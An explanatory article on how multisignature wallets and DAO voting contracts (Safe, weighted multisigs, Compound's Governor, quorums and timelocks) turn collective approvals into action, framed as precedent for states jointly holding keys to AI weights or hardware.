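# Multisignature wallets and DAO votes as precedents for treaty-controlled AI keys

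## What does it mean for code to enforce a collective decision?

A multisignature wallet, or multisig, is an account on a digital ledger that acts only when enough of its listed signers have signed the same action. A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, is a group that keeps its voting rules, and often its funds, in computer programs on such a ledger. In the purest form of both, software carries out what the group has approved, without an official in between. People have used multisigs since about 2011 and DAOs since 2016, mostly to look after money. Their record also bears on how several states could jointly hold the cryptographic keys to a powerful AI system.

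Most votes take effect only when people carry out the result. When a company's shareholders vote to pay a dividend, a finance officer still has to instruct a bank to send the money, and the bank has to comply. Public elections have the same gap between result and effect. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the US Congress, which certifies a presidential election by formally counting the electoral votes. Anyone in such a chain can delay, make mistakes or refuse. People harmed by a refusal can go to court, but sometimes the refusal is a good thing, because the result was fraudulent or absurd.

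When code enforces a vote, the program that holds the money includes the condition "pay only if the group has approved." Once the program records an approval, the payment needs no further consent. This protects the majority from an obstructive official, but it also removes the person who might have noticed that something was wrong. Pahari and colleagues point out that such a program will also execute a malicious proposal that meets the rules.

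### Keys and signatures

A key is a secret number, too long for anyone to guess, that lets its holder sign or decrypt. Software uses it to compute a second number that the holder can safely publish. As far as anyone knows, no existing computer can work out the secret number from the public one. To sign a message, the holder's software combines the secret number with the message to produce another number, called a digital signature. Anyone with the message, the signature and the public number can check by arithmetic that they belong together. The check fails if someone changes even one digit of a signed payment or attaches its signature to a different payment.

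The check shows only that someone with the secret number signed exactly this message. It doesn't show who signed, whether they understood what they were signing, or whether they had been threatened. Anyone with a copy of a key can act as its holder, and the software cannot tell the two apart.

In a multisig, a signer is a person or body whose key counts towards an approval, and the threshold is the number of signatures an action needs. A 3-of-5 wallet acts when any three of its five signers have signed.

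### Why a network of strangers runs the program as written

A signature has an effect only if some record changes when it arrives. On a blockchain, that record is a ledger, and many independent operators keep full copies of it. Users send signed transactions, operators bundle them into blocks, and each block contains a mathematical fingerprint of the one before it, so an alteration to an old entry shows up in every later block. A smart contract is a program stored on this ledger with its own balance and data. It runs only when someone sends it a transaction, and the outcome becomes part of the ledger.

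The operators have never met and have no particular loyalty to the people whose programs they run. They run them faithfully mainly because they can check one another. The same contract with the same inputs gives the same result on every machine. When one operator proposes a block, the others rerun its transactions on their own copies and discard the block if their results differ. If an operator credited itself with a DAO's treasury, the others would discard its block and it would lose the reward for producing a valid one. An operator can more easily leave out a transaction it dislikes, but the next operator can earn a fee by including it.

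Users can check the rules as well. Developers usually publish a contract's source code on Etherscan, a website for inspecting Ethereum, the blockchain on which most large DAOs run. According to Pahari and colleagues, the site compiles the published code and compares the result with the program on the ledger. A DAO member who can read code can therefore learn the rules without relying on someone else's description, though in practice few members can.

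This guarantee holds only while operators keep agreeing to run the contract as written. If enough of them adopt software with different rules or a different history, which is called a fork, they can undo what a contract did. A contract also has direct control only over what is on the ledger. It can move tokens recorded there and change other contracts, but it can't control a bank or a data centre unless someone has built a machine there that acts on what the ledger records.

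### Three arrangements that people confuse

Suppose a group wants to pay an auditor from its common fund. "The members decide and the code enforces it" could describe any of three set-ups that differ in what the code checks.

The simplest arrangement is a multisig on its own. One signer drafts the payment, others sign it, and the wallet can pay once the signatures reach the threshold. There is no separate ballot, since approving the payment also authorises it. The signers are a small, closed group. *Who to regulate?*, a European Central Bank working paper by Born, Gati and colleagues, notes that some projects in decentralised finance (financial services that run on smart contracts) rely on multisigs in this way, both to store tokens and to approve software upgrades.

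In a DAO with binding votes, people vote with governance tokens, which can be traded, and a contract carries out the result. *SoK*, a survey of attacks on DAOs (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2024), explains why DAOs count tokens rather than people. A blockchain shows only addresses, and one person can create as many as they like, so "one address, one vote" would let whoever created the most addresses win. Tokens cost money and resemble voting shares in a company, including the drawback that anyone can buy them.

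The contract that runs the vote generally works from a snapshot, a record of who held how many votes at a fixed moment. It checks whether a majority was in favour and whether turnout reached the quorum, the minimum number of votes needed for a valid result. If the proposal passes, anyone can send the transaction that makes the contract carry it out. Pahari and colleagues examined 48 public, active DAOs on Ethereum, chosen for the size of their treasuries as of May 2024, and found 24 that hold their votes on the blockchain this way.

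The other 24 follow a third pattern, in which token holders vote and a trusted party carries out the result. All of them vote through a website called Snapshot, which uses each voter's blockchain address to authenticate the vote but records it off the blockchain, free of charge. The trusted party is nearly always a multisig whose signers are well-known members of the DAO. Pahari and colleagues describe these votes as non-binding, since the signers can block a passed proposal by doing nothing. If the wallet checks only signatures, its code also doesn't prevent the signers from making a payment nobody voted for.

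So in half of these DAOs, officials carry out the vote as they would an ordinary one, except that these officials hold keys. A thief needs enough signatures to rob a multisig, but can rob a DAO with binding votes by buying or borrowing enough tokens to win one. In the third arrangement, where signers carry out the vote, a purchased majority may achieve nothing because the signers can decline to act on it, but a thief who gets enough signatures doesn't need the vote.

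Uniswap, a DAO that governs a large trading protocol, first takes a free poll on Snapshot and then holds a binding vote on the blockchain. Pahari and colleagues found that more people vote in the poll, but far more tokens are cast in the binding vote, where large holders turn out. The poll is customary, but a proposer can skip it, and a proposal that passes the binding vote can take effect whatever the poll's result.

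The categories overlap somewhat, because some DAOs with binding votes let a veto authority, typically a multisig, cancel an approved proposal before the contract executes it. Pahari and colleagues count only 15 of the 48 large DAOs as having no overseer, such as a vetoer or a certifier, who could stop a malicious proposal.

### What the members can decide

These groups approve more than payments. Born and colleagues sorted the proposals of four large DAOs by type and found that most common were changes to risk parameters, the settings that determine how much risk a running financial protocol takes on. Such votes can take effect quickly, as their account of March 2023 shows. Silicon Valley Bank had failed while holding about $3.3 billion of the reserves behind USDC, a token meant to be worth one dollar, and USDC fell as low as 87 cents. MakerDAO, which issues a dollar token called DAI, had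 about $3.1 billion of USDC among its collateral. Its risk team proposed emergency changes, including a cut in the daily limit on new DAI issued against USDC from 950 million to 250 million, and the members approved and implemented them within 48 hours.

Although that is fast for a vote, it is slow for a software emergency. Born and colleagues write that a DAO typically needs a vote even to fix a bug, and that it has no accountable person at the centre who could act sooner.

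Members of a DAO can also change its voting rules. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) lists this as one of the features that distinguish a DAO. Token holders can amend the governance contract, the program that sets who decides and how, and they make decisions by referendum, whereas traditional organisations hire managers to make decisions. Whoever controls the outcome of a single vote may therefore be able to change the rules for the next one.

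"Collective" also needs some qualification. In the four DAOs that Born and colleagues studied, governance tokens were spread over tens or hundreds of thousands of addresses, but the 100 largest addresses held more than 80 per cent of the tokens. Some of those addresses belong to exchanges that keep tokens for many customers, so the figure overstates how concentrated ownership is. Even so, most members had very little voting weight.

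DAO members also lack the legal status of shareholders. Shareholders can sue, but DAO members have often had only the code to rely on. A share creates a legal relationship between its owner and the company, while a governance token, as Born and colleagues observe, confers rights without a formal legal framework. A few jurisdictions, including Wyoming and the Cayman Islands, now let a DAO register as a legal entity, but there is no generally accepted definition of a DAO.

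### From Bitcoin scripts to DAO treasuries

The multisig began as a remedy for theft and loss. In August 2011, Andresen (2011) argued in *New standard transaction types*, a message to Bitcoin developers, that multi-signature transactions looked like the fastest path to wallets that are both secure and hard to lose. That October, Andresen (2011) proposed in *M-of-N Standard Transactions* a standard type of Bitcoin transaction that requires signatures from M of N possible signers. One of his examples was a 2-of-2 wallet that protects a single owner, whose computer a thief may have compromised, by also requiring a signature from a protection service. Another was escrow, where, unlike in the first example, the parties have reason to distrust each other.

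Bitcoin's scripts could express little more than simple conditions of this sort. Ethereum, which started in 2015, let anyone put a general-purpose program on the ledger. A year later, a group used it to set up the first DAO, called The DAO. An attacker took about $50 million worth of Ethereum's currency from The DAO before it had begun to operate, which led to a fork of Ethereum.

DAOs recovered with the growth of decentralised finance, whose protocols needed someone to set their parameters and spend their income. Uniswap issued its governance token, UNI, in September 2020. According to Born and colleagues, 15 per cent of the supply went to the protocol's users, 40 per cent to its team, investors and advisers, and 45 per cent to a treasury controlled by UNI holders.

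The sums under such control are now large, though the totals are rough. Born and colleagues put all DAO treasuries at about $21.5 billion in May 2023, with some 2.2 million active voters and proposers, and Feichtinger and colleagues put them above $30 billion in 2024. Uniswap's treasury, one of the biggest, held about $812 million in 2026, according to its governance site DUNI. Much of this wealth consists of the DAOs' own tokens. In September 2025, Uniswap's treasury held 37 per cent of all UNI, according to the centralization study by Pahari and colleagues, and would get far less than the listed value if it tried to sell them all at once. Even after a heavy discount, the amounts have been large enough to attract capable thieves for a decade.

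### Treaty-controlled AI keys

A treaty-controlled AI key is a key, or a set of key shares, that treaty members hold and that anyone would need in order to use certain AI weights, run certain hardware or change that hardware's rules. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and an encrypted copy of them is useless without the decryption key. A key share is a fragment of a key that works only when combined with enough other shares. Hardware could also require signatures, for instance by not starting a large computation until enough treaty members had signed a permit for it. The designers would face the same problem as users of multisigs and DAOs, which is that the parties distrust one another and each wants decisions that no member can block, fake or ignore outside the agreed rule. An international secretariat could count the votes and hold the only key, but a state that gained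 influence over the secretariat could then do all three. A threshold prevents one member from blocking the rest, signatures make a forged approval detectable, and automatic execution leaves no official free to ignore the result. Half of the large DAOs that Pahari and colleagues examined have given up automatic execution in exchange for free voting and a person who can refuse to carry out the result.

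## How does a multisignature wallet turn approvals into action?

On Ethereum, a multisig is usually a smart contract. Safe is a widely used example, and its source code is public. Suppose five people run a common fund through a Safe with a threshold of three approvals, and they want to pay an auditor 10 ether (Ethereum's currency).

### One payment through a Safe wallet

An ordinary Ethereum account has one private key, and the network checks that key's signature before moving any money. A contract has no private key, so Safe must check signatures in its own code, as the Safe Foundation explains in the wallet's documentation. To do so, the contract stores the threshold and the addresses of the five signers, whom Safe calls owners.

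One of the five signers writes a draft of the payment. It specifies the recipient, the amount, any instructions (needed when the recipient is another contract) and the type of operation. The usual type, a call, sends money or instructions to another account. A delegatecall instead makes the wallet run another contract's code as if it were its own, so that code can change anything in the wallet, including the list of signers. Five more fields cover fees and refunds, and a final field holds a serial number called the nonce.

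The signers' software reduces the draft to a hash, a fixed-length number computed from the draft by a standard formula, and the signers sign the hash. Changing one digit of the draft produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two drafts with the same hash, so signing it commits the signer to the whole draft. *Safe*, the contract's source code by George and Meissner, also includes the network's identifying number and the wallet's address in the hash. The same five people may run a second Safe, or have one at the same address on another network, and without these two items a signature meant for one wallet could release money from the other.

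Three of the five now sign, each on their own device and possibly days apart, without sending anything to the blockchain. Someone then submits the draft and the three signatures to the contract and pays the network's fee. That person needn't be a signer. The contract goes through these steps:

1. It computes the hash again from the fields it has received and from its own counter, which holds the next unused nonce, and then raises the counter by one.
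2. From the hash and each signature, it works out which address signed, and looks for that address on its stored list.
3. It requires the signatures to arrive in ascending order of address, a cheap way to make sure that no signer counts twice.
4. If three signatures pass, it makes the payment. If not, the transaction reverts, which means that the network undoes all its effects, including the change to the counter.

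If the person submitting the payment has raised the amount to 100 ether, the contract computes a different hash, the calculation in step 2 gives addresses that aren't on the list, and the payment fails. A signer can also be a contract, such as another Safe, in which case one of the five signers is a committee with its own threshold.

The nonce prevents anyone from using the same three signatures to pay the auditor twice. Once the payment goes through, the counter advances and the old signatures no longer match. The nonce also puts transactions in a queue, because a payment signed with number 42 can run only when the counter is at 42. If the signers approve two transactions with that number, only one can take effect. They can therefore withdraw an approval by approving a different transaction with the same number and executing it first. OpenZeppelin, a smart-contract security company, advises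 signers who see two transactions with the same nonce to check that the replacement is intentional.

The signed message contains no expiry date. An approval given in January still works in June if the counter hasn't changed, even if the group has since fallen out with the auditor. But the contract checks its current list of signers when it executes a transaction, so removing a signer cancels that person's outstanding approvals.

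A signing device may show only a hash, so the signer must trust other software to show which payment the hash represents. Attackers have exploited this weakness. OpenZeppelin offers a tool that recomputes the hash from the payment's details so that the signer can compare the two hashes, but this helps only if the signer does it every time.

### Changing the signers and bypassing them

The five can add or remove a signer, or change the threshold to any number from one to the number of signers. These changes require three signatures, just as paying the auditor does, so three signers can expel the other two or lower the threshold to one.

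Bernardo, Cauderlier and colleagues (2019), in *Mi-Cho-Coq, a framework for certifying Tezos Smart Contracts*, describe a multisig for the Tezos blockchain that also uses a single threshold for both ordinary operations and replacing the keys and the threshold. They gave a machine-checked proof of what each call to the contract does. But their method couldn't express properties of the contract over its whole lifetime, so they did not prove that nobody can reuse an old signature.

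Safe's owners can also attach modules, which are separate contracts with permission to move the wallet's money without the owners' signatures. An allowance module, for example, lets one person spend up to a daily limit, and a recovery module restores access under conditions set in advance. The owners must approve a module before it can operate, but they don't approve what it does afterwards. The threshold alone therefore doesn't show how many keys it takes to move money. A badly chosen module may let a single key move the money in a 4-of-5 wallet, which is why the Safe Foundation's *Overview* calls modules security-critical.

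Guards, by contrast, are contracts that inspect each transaction before and after execution and can refuse it, for instance because the recipient isn't on an approved list. Safe also passes the signatures to the guard, so a guard could add the higher threshold that the basic wallet lacks by requiring a fourth signature for any change to the list of signers. But the guard also inspects the transaction that would remove it, so a faulty guard can block every transaction, including its own removal. Safe Foundation's *Guards* warns that this can lock up the funds.

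Guards once inspected only transactions that the owners had signed. A developer pointed out on GitHub, a code-sharing site, that any installed module bypassed the guard. Version 1.5.0 of George and Meissner's code has a second type of guard, for modules, which the owners must install separately.

### Bitcoin attaches the condition to the money

In Bitcoin, each sum on the ledger carries a short script that sets the conditions for spending it. In Andresen's M-of-N transactions, the script contains the list of keys and the number that must sign. There is no wallet contract with a list that its members can edit. Spending a sum uses up its ledger entry and creates new entries for the recipients, so a signature for the old entry cannot be reused and Bitcoin needs no counter.

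To replace a signer on Bitcoin, the old quorum has to sign a transfer of the group's money to a new entry with a new list of keys. Any money later paid to the old address is still controlled by the old keys. Scripts can also impose waiting times, but ordinary ones can't restrict where the money goes, so Bitcoin has little that corresponds to Safe's modules and guards. The signers therefore have fewer options, though there are also fewer parts for an attacker to exploit.

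In the original design, the script also publicly revealed how many keys there were and how many had to sign. Taproot, a 2021 upgrade, lets users hide these conditions. *Enabling Threshold Custody for the Lightning Network with Nested Threshold Multi-Signatures* (Gerhart, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) describes newer methods that go further and give the whole group one key and one signature, so that its payments look to outsiders like those of one person. MuSig2 needs every member to take part, while FROST works with any agreed number of them.

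Unlike such merged signatures, an ordinary multisig lets members and observers see who signed each transaction and makes it easy to give members different weights, according to Sui's *Multisig Authentication*, documentation for a newer blockchain. Secrecy about who signed may suit a company guarding its treasury, but states sharing control of an AI system would probably want a record of who approved what.

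### When signatures count for different amounts

In Safe's core contracts, every signature counts the same. Schubotz explains in *What is a transaction guard?* that a Safe with any other scheme needs a module or a guard. Several other blockchains have built-in weighted multisigs, all of which add up the weights of the valid signatures and compare the total with a threshold.

XRP Ledger's *Multi-Signing* gives the example of a company account with a threshold of 3. The chief executive has a weight of 3, each of three vice presidents has 2, and each of three directors has 1. A transaction can therefore be approved by the chief executive alone, two vice presidents, a vice president and a director, or all three directors. Weights can also make one person indispensable. Viem's *Weighted Owners*, written for the Tempo blockchain, gives Alice a weight of 2 and Bob and Carol 1 each, again with a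 threshold of 3. Bob and Carol together reach only 2, so every approval requires Alice and at least one of them.

XRP Ledger allows up to 32 signers and Sui up to 10. The two systems also differ in how a group changes its rules. On XRP Ledger, the current signers can approve a new list, but according to *SignerListSet*, the network rejects a list whose combined weight could never reach its threshold. Sui computes an account's address from its keys, weights and threshold, so a group that changes any of them gets a new address and has to move its assets there, much as on Bitcoin.

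Stellar, a payment network, lets an account set different thresholds for different kinds of action. Stellar's *Signatures and Multisig* sorts operations into low, medium and high. Payments are medium, and changes to the signers are high. In one example, three people share an account, each with a weight of 1. Any of them can make a payment alone, but all three must sign to add or remove someone. In another, a firm issues credit on the network. Its main key has a weight of 2 and stays offline, while a second key with a weight of 1 approves customers, which is a low operation. A thief who stole the second key could approve customers but couldn't issue credit.

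EOSIO, the software behind several blockchains, does something similar with a hierarchy of named permissions, each of which can have its own weights and threshold. EOSIO's *Accounts and Permissions* shows an account with permissions such as "active", "family", "friends" and "lawyer". According to XPR Network's *Accounts and Permissions*, which documents a related blockchain, a permission can change only itself and those below it, so the holders of an everyday permission can't change the ones above it. This is a better model for a treaty than Safe's single threshold, because states could set a low threshold for approving a routine computation and a high one for expelling a member.

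A weighted list of signers gives no protection if another key can control the account alone. On XRP Ledger, an account starts with a master key, which can also replace the list of signers, so a group that wants its list to be the only authority has to disable that key. On Stellar, a group can do the same by setting the master key's weight to zero. Stellar warns that an owner who does this carelessly can be locked out permanently.

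### A laboratory with five members

Suppose five states run a joint AI laboratory and must approve each large computation with their keys. States A and B have a weight of 3 each, C has 2, and D and E have 1 each, for a total of 10.

With a threshold of 7, no state has a veto. If A refuses to sign, the other four still have 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7. They can also act if A loses its key, but then all four must sign every time. The smallest groups that can act are A and B with any one other state, or either A or B with all three smaller states. C has twice the weight of D but no more influence, because C, D and E are interchangeable in all of these groups.

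At a threshold of 8, A has a veto because the other four states have a combined weight of only 7. B has a veto for the same reason. A and B also need either C or both D and E, so C's extra weight now matters. But unlike a diplomatic veto, a veto held through a key depends on the key surviving. If A's key burns in a fire, the laboratory stops, even though all five governments want it to continue. If replacing a key also takes a weight of 8, they can't give A a new one either.

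Setting separate thresholds of 7 for computations and 8 for changes to the list would solve part of the problem. The other four members couldn't expel A, which they could do if 7 sufficed for everything. If A lost its key, they could keep running the laboratory, but they could never restore A's vote, and either D or E could stop any computation. The members would need a separate recovery procedure, and whoever controlled it would hold some of the power that the weights were meant to distribute.

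### Stolen keys and lost keys

A higher threshold makes theft harder and accidental lock-out easier. Gerhart and colleagues point out that in a wallet with n keys and a threshold of t, the funds remain safe if a thief gets up to t − 1 keys and remain usable if the owners lose up to n − t. These two numbers add up to n − 1, so with five equal keys, raising the threshold by one lets the group survive one more stolen key but one fewer lost key.

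Suppose a thief has a 5 per cent chance of copying each key over some period, independently of the others. To control a 3-of-5 wallet, the thief needs at least three keys. The chance of getting exactly three is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95², or about 0.113 per cent, where 10 is the number of ways to choose three keys from five. Adding the chances of getting four or five brings the total to about 0.12 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for a wallet with one key. If the owners also have an independent 5 per cent chance of losing each key, the chance that they lose at least three, and so have too few left to use the wallet, is also about 0.12 per cent. The table extends the calculation to other thresholds and to the laboratory.

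| Rule | Thief can act | Members can't act |
|---|---|---|
| One key | 5% | 5% |
| 2-of-5 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4-of-5 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 5-of-5 | 0.00003% | 23% |
| Laboratory, threshold 7 | 0.04% | 1.6% |
| Laboratory, threshold 8 | 0.013% | 10% |

Moving the laboratory's threshold from 7 to 8 cuts the risk of theft to about a third but makes a standstill six times as likely, mainly because the loss of either A's or B's key would now stop the work, and the chance of that is almost 10 per cent. An equal 4-of-5 rule would make both theft and a standstill less likely than the threshold of 8 does, because a thief would need four keys instead of three and no single loss would stop the work. Giving two states a veto therefore has security drawbacks as well as political ones. All these figures assume that keys are lost or stolen independently, but a single flaw in software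 that every signer uses could expose all the keys at once.

Ray and Saraswathi (2025), in *Optimal Threshold Signatures in Bitcoin*, look for the threshold that minimises the owner's expected loss. They describe the threshold by a fraction τ, the share of the keys that must sign, so that 3-of-5 is 0.6. Let p be the probability that the owner can reach the threshold and q the probability that an attacker can, and assume that the two are independent. If the owner can't reach it, the whole value V is lost, either to the attacker or because nobody can get at it. If both can, each has an even chance of getting to the money first. The expected loss is therefore

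V × [½pq + (1 − p)].

Both probabilities fall as the threshold rises. Ray and Saraswathi assume that p = 1 − aτ²/2 and q = 1 − bτ²/2, where a and b measure how quickly a rising threshold shuts out the owner and the attacker. Inserting these into the expected loss and setting its derivative to zero gives the best threshold:

τ* = √((b − a)/(ab)).

With the illustrative values a = 1 and b = 2.5, the resulting threshold is about 0.77, between 3-of-4 and 4-of-5. A threshold above zero makes sense only if b is larger than a, meaning that raising the threshold hampers the attacker more than the owner.

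Surprisingly, they conclude from the formula that owners who store their keys more securely should require more signatures. In their model, better storage means a larger b, so each increase in the threshold does more to keep the attacker out and justifies a greater risk of lock-out. This conclusion depends heavily on the curves they chose. In the calculation with five independent keys, cutting the chance of theft from 5 to 1 per cent per key, with the chance of loss still at 5 per cent, instead makes the lower threshold slightly better. The combined risk of theft and lock-out is then about 0.10 per cent for 2-of-5 and 0.12 per cent for 3-of-5.

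The model also treats 2-of-3 and 4-of-6 as the same, since both have τ = 2/3, and Ray and Saraswathi leave the difference to later research. If each key has an independent 5 per cent chance of being stolen, a thief has about a 0.7 per cent chance of succeeding against 2-of-3 and less than a 0.01 per cent chance against 4-of-6. If each key has the same chance of being lost, the larger group is also less likely to lock itself out. The paper explains the owner's trade-off clearly, but its formula is not a sound basis for choosing the number of signers in a treaty.

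The best threshold may also change over time, because signers die, retire and lose their keys. Ray and Saraswathi describe a company whose three executives hold a 2-of-3 wallet. After a year any one of the three can act, and after five years the chairman can act alone, so the money could be recovered even if all three executives died. In their model, a falling threshold is best when the owner's and the attacker's chances of having enough signatures both shrink over the years. If the attacker's chances grow faster than the owner's shrink, the threshold should rise instead. The model leaves out disputes among the signers. Under a treaty with a falling threshold, a member that failed to win the others' approval could wait until it no longer needed their approval.

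## How does a DAO turn a vote into action?

A multisig checks signatures against a short list of signers. A DAO with binding votes lets anyone who buys tokens take part, so its contract also needs rules about who can make a proposal, whose tokens count and when voting ends. Many DAOs copied theirs from Compound, a lending protocol on Ethereum where holders of the COMP token control the settings. OpenZeppelin later built its own version of Compound's voting contract, Governor, from modules that a DAO can combine. Governor Bravo, which Compound used until early 2025, is a convenient example because its documentation gives a number for almost every step.

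### A proposal contains its own instructions

Suppose Compound's members want to pay an auditor in dollar tokens. The proposer submits an instruction that names the token's contract, the function to run (a transfer), the auditor's address and the amount. OpenZeppelin's *How to set up on-chain governance* gives an example of such a grant, which takes one instruction. Bravo allows up to ten, so the same proposal could also change an interest rate. The proposer adds a plain-language description, but the contract runs only the instructions and can't check whether the description matches them.

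OpenZeppelin's contract computes a hash from the instructions and the description and uses it as the proposal's identifier. To save fees, it doesn't store the instructions. Whoever later triggers the payment must supply them again, and if that person changes the amount, the hash won't match any proposal that passed. Safe protects its payments in much the same way, but its nonce makes every payment unique. A DAO that wants to pay the same auditor the same amount twice has to change the description, according to OpenZeppelin's *Governance*.

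According to Compound, an address needs 25,000 COMP in voting power to submit a proposal. This threshold keeps out spam. Someone with less can lock up 100 COMP and publish a draft, which becomes a proposal once other holders assign it enough votes. If the proposer's voting power falls below the threshold before the proposal takes effect, anyone can cancel it.

Most other DAOs also restrict who can make proposals. Pahari and colleagues found that only two of the 48 DAOs they sampled, Maker and DxDao, let anybody make one. In 13, only an approved group can make proposals, so even a majority of token holders could not put a change to a vote without help from someone in that group.

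### Whose tokens count

Bravo opens voting two days after a proposal arrives. Compound originally waited only one block, which takes seconds. *Governance Analysis Period* (2021), a proposal that Compound's members approved, lengthened the wait so that people could check new code for errors and move their tokens or voting rights in time for the vote. It also extended voting from about 2.6 days to 3.

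Pahari and colleagues found that 11 DAOs waited one to seven days before opening a vote and 8 had no wait. ENS, which registers readable names for blockchain addresses, was among the DAOs that opened voting in the next block. An ENS proposal called for a 24-hour wait on the grounds that such a short one "leaves the DAO open to attack."

When the wait ends, the contract takes its snapshot of how many votes each address holds. This stops a holder from voting with 1,000 tokens, sending them to a second address and voting with them again, because the second address held nothing at the time of the snapshot. However, someone who sells all their tokens an hour after the snapshot can still vote during the next three days, even though they no longer have a financial stake in the result.

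The snapshot records delegated votes, and on Compound a token carries no vote until its owner delegates it, either to themselves or to one other address. The owner keeps the token and can change the delegate at any time, but the change doesn't affect a vote whose snapshot has passed. Delegation lets people who don't follow the debates give their votes to someone who does, but many never do. As of December 2025, Uniswap's holders had delegated 226 million of 1 billion tokens. Holders in Arbitrum, a network that makes Ethereum transactions cheaper, had delegated only 358 million of 10 billion. Both figures come from *DVP-Quorum for ArbitrumDAO*, a discussion on Arbitrum's forum.

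### How the contract decides who won

On Compound, voting lasts three days. Voters choose for, against or abstain, and pay a transaction fee to vote. Everyone can see the running total. Pahari and colleagues note that people whose side is already winning may therefore not bother to pay the fee.

A proposal passes under Bravo if the votes in favour outnumber those against and meet a quorum of 400,000, so a result of 390,000 to nothing fails. OpenZeppelin's standard module also counts abstentions towards the quorum, so a holder can help a vote reach it without taking sides. According to OpenZeppelin, most DAOs with such contracts set the quorum at 4 per cent of the token supply.

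Some DAOs also count votes against a proposal towards the quorum, so opponents can help a proposal pass by voting against it. If the quorum is 100 and the vote is 60 to 45, the proposal passes. If the 45 opponents had not voted, it would have failed. Opponents in such a DAO have to guess the turnout before they decide whether to vote. Optimism, a network similar to Arbitrum, counts every vote towards the quorum, while Compound and Uniswap count only votes in favour.

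A fixed closing time also rewards people who vote at the last minute. Three DAOs in the sample, Angle, Origin and Frax, add two days if a proposal reaches its quorum late. Lido, which pools its users' ether to earn rewards from the network, accepts only "no" votes on the last day. Maker has no closing time, so a proposal can take effect whenever it has more support than the current leading proposal, even long after it was introduced.

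### The wait before execution

Once a proposal is approved, anyone can send the transaction that passes it to a second contract, the timelock, which delays it for two days. The timelock, rather than the voting contract, holds the money and has the power to change the protocol. A DAO can therefore replace its voting contract without moving anything else, as Compound did when it adopted Bravo.

The wait gives users who dislike a decision time to take their money out. On Compound, members can set it to between 2 and 30 days, according to cursedid0l's technical blog post *compound v2 proposal execution and timelock*. An approval expires if nobody carries it out within 14 days after the wait ends, whereas a signature on a Safe payment doesn't expire.

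After the two days, anyone can send a final transaction that makes the timelock carry out the instructions. The sender needs no tokens and can't change the instructions, so the losing side can't stall the decision as long as one person is willing to pay the fee. OpenZeppelin's timelock also lets a DAO open this step to everyone, but it has an administrator role whose holder can decide who can queue and execute actions. OpenZeppelin advises whoever sets up the contract to give up that role promptly, because someone who kept it could bypass the voters.

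A change takes at least a week, counting the two days before the vote, three days of voting and two days afterwards. Boardroom, a company that makes governance tools for DAOs, says this delay became a problem for Compound after a failed upgrade to its oracle, the component that supplies prices. The DAO could not fix the error any faster than it could make an ordinary change.

A decision made this way can be permanent. In August 2026, the members of Seamless, another lending project, voted on whether to shut it down. According to Seamless, the proposal went onto the blockchain on 6 August and voting began two days later. It received 1.69 million votes in favour and none against, with a quorum of 1.5 million. The proposal, *Seamless DAO Sunset*, required the voting contract and timelocks to permanently lose all control over the protocol, so that nobody could later buy up the tokens to gain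 authority over users' assets.

### When people carry out the result

A month later, the trading protocol Balancer decided to close, but its members voted off the blockchain, on Snapshot. The Block's *Balancer proposes winding down protocol and distributing treasury to BAL holders* (2026) describes a plan to give contributors notice until the end of October 2026 and restrict the trading pools to withdrawals. From the end of May 2027, holders would have six months to exchange their tokens for a share of a treasury worth at least $9 million, with further payments continuing into 2028. Protos' *Abracadabra blames hacks for shutdown amid ‘looting’ claims* reports that the members approved the plan. A contract could make the payments, but it couldn't dismiss staff or settle legal matters, so Balancer's members depend on people to keep carrying out the plan long after the vote.

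Multisig signers execute most Snapshot results, and they can block a valid result as easily as a malicious one. SuperRare, a DAO for an art market, tries to make its signers accountable by electing them. It also checks candidates' identities so that it could take legal action against a signer who misused the position.

Pahari and colleagues also describe a method, which SuperRare and CowSwap use, that doesn't need trusted signers. Anyone can put down a deposit and assert that a proposal passed. The result stands unless someone puts down a deposit to challenge it, in which case the token holders of a different protocol rule on the dispute and the loser forfeits their deposit. This prevents the DAO's own officials from blocking a result, but it lets outsiders decide disputes.

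### What 48 large DAOs have chosen

Pahari and colleagues picked their 48 DAOs by treasury size in May 2024. They excluded private DAOs, where only a small group can decide, and DAOs that had not held a vote in the previous six months. Their counts therefore cover large, active, public DAOs on Ethereum and may not apply to the many smaller ones.

In 38 of the 48 DAOs, including all 24 that vote on Snapshot, someone can cancel a proposal before it takes effect. Cancellation is less common among the 24 DAOs with binding votes, where only 14 allow it. In three of those 14, Uniswap, Ampleforth and Origin, the power belongs to the proposer, so it offers little protection if the proposer is the attacker.

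Of the 24 DAOs, 15 have binding votes and no overseer, and 11 have an authority that can veto proposals. The two groups overlap, apparently because Lido and Frax each run two procedures, only one of which has a veto. Nine of the 24 have no execution delay, so a proposal can take effect as soon as it passes. The rest wait between one and three days.

Pahari and colleagues then looked for DAOs with three weaknesses: anyone can buy votes on the open market, nothing prevents late voting, and nobody oversees the result. Seven had all three: Uniswap, Radicle, Gitcoin, Silo, Ampleforth, Hop and Cryptex. The late-voting criterion did little to narrow the list, since 44 of the 48 DAOs lacked protection against it. A DAO with all three weaknesses can still be expensive to capture. At December 2025 prices, the tokens needed to meet Uniswap's quorum were worth about $200 million.

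The sample is more than two years old, and some entries are out of date. Compound was one of the 44, but ScopeLift's *Compound Governor Contracts Upgrade* (2025) replaced Bravo with an OpenZeppelin-based contract that extends the vote when a proposal reaches quorum late. Balancer, one of the 24 that vote on Snapshot, is closing. Uniswap seems to have changed less, since it still had no safeguard beyond the vote itself in December 2025, according to the comparison on Arbitrum's forum.

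### Quorums and low turnout

A quorum prevents a handful of people from deciding while everyone else is absent. But if it is too high for the usual turnout, the DAO can't decide anything, even when nobody objects. The table uses figures from the same comparison to show how small the margin between turnout and quorum is in some DAOs. The turnout column gives the lowest and highest turnout in the last five votes.

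| DAO | Quorum (votes) | Share of all tokens | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrum, constitutional changes | 217 million | 2.2% | 213–263 million |
| Uniswap | 40 million | 4% | 23–52 million |
| Lido | 50 million | 5% | 51–55 million |
| Optimism | 25.6 million | 0.5% | 46–62 million |
| ENS | 1 million | 1% | 1.3–1.6 million |
| Aave, lower of two quorums | 320,000 | 2% | 581,000–936,000 |

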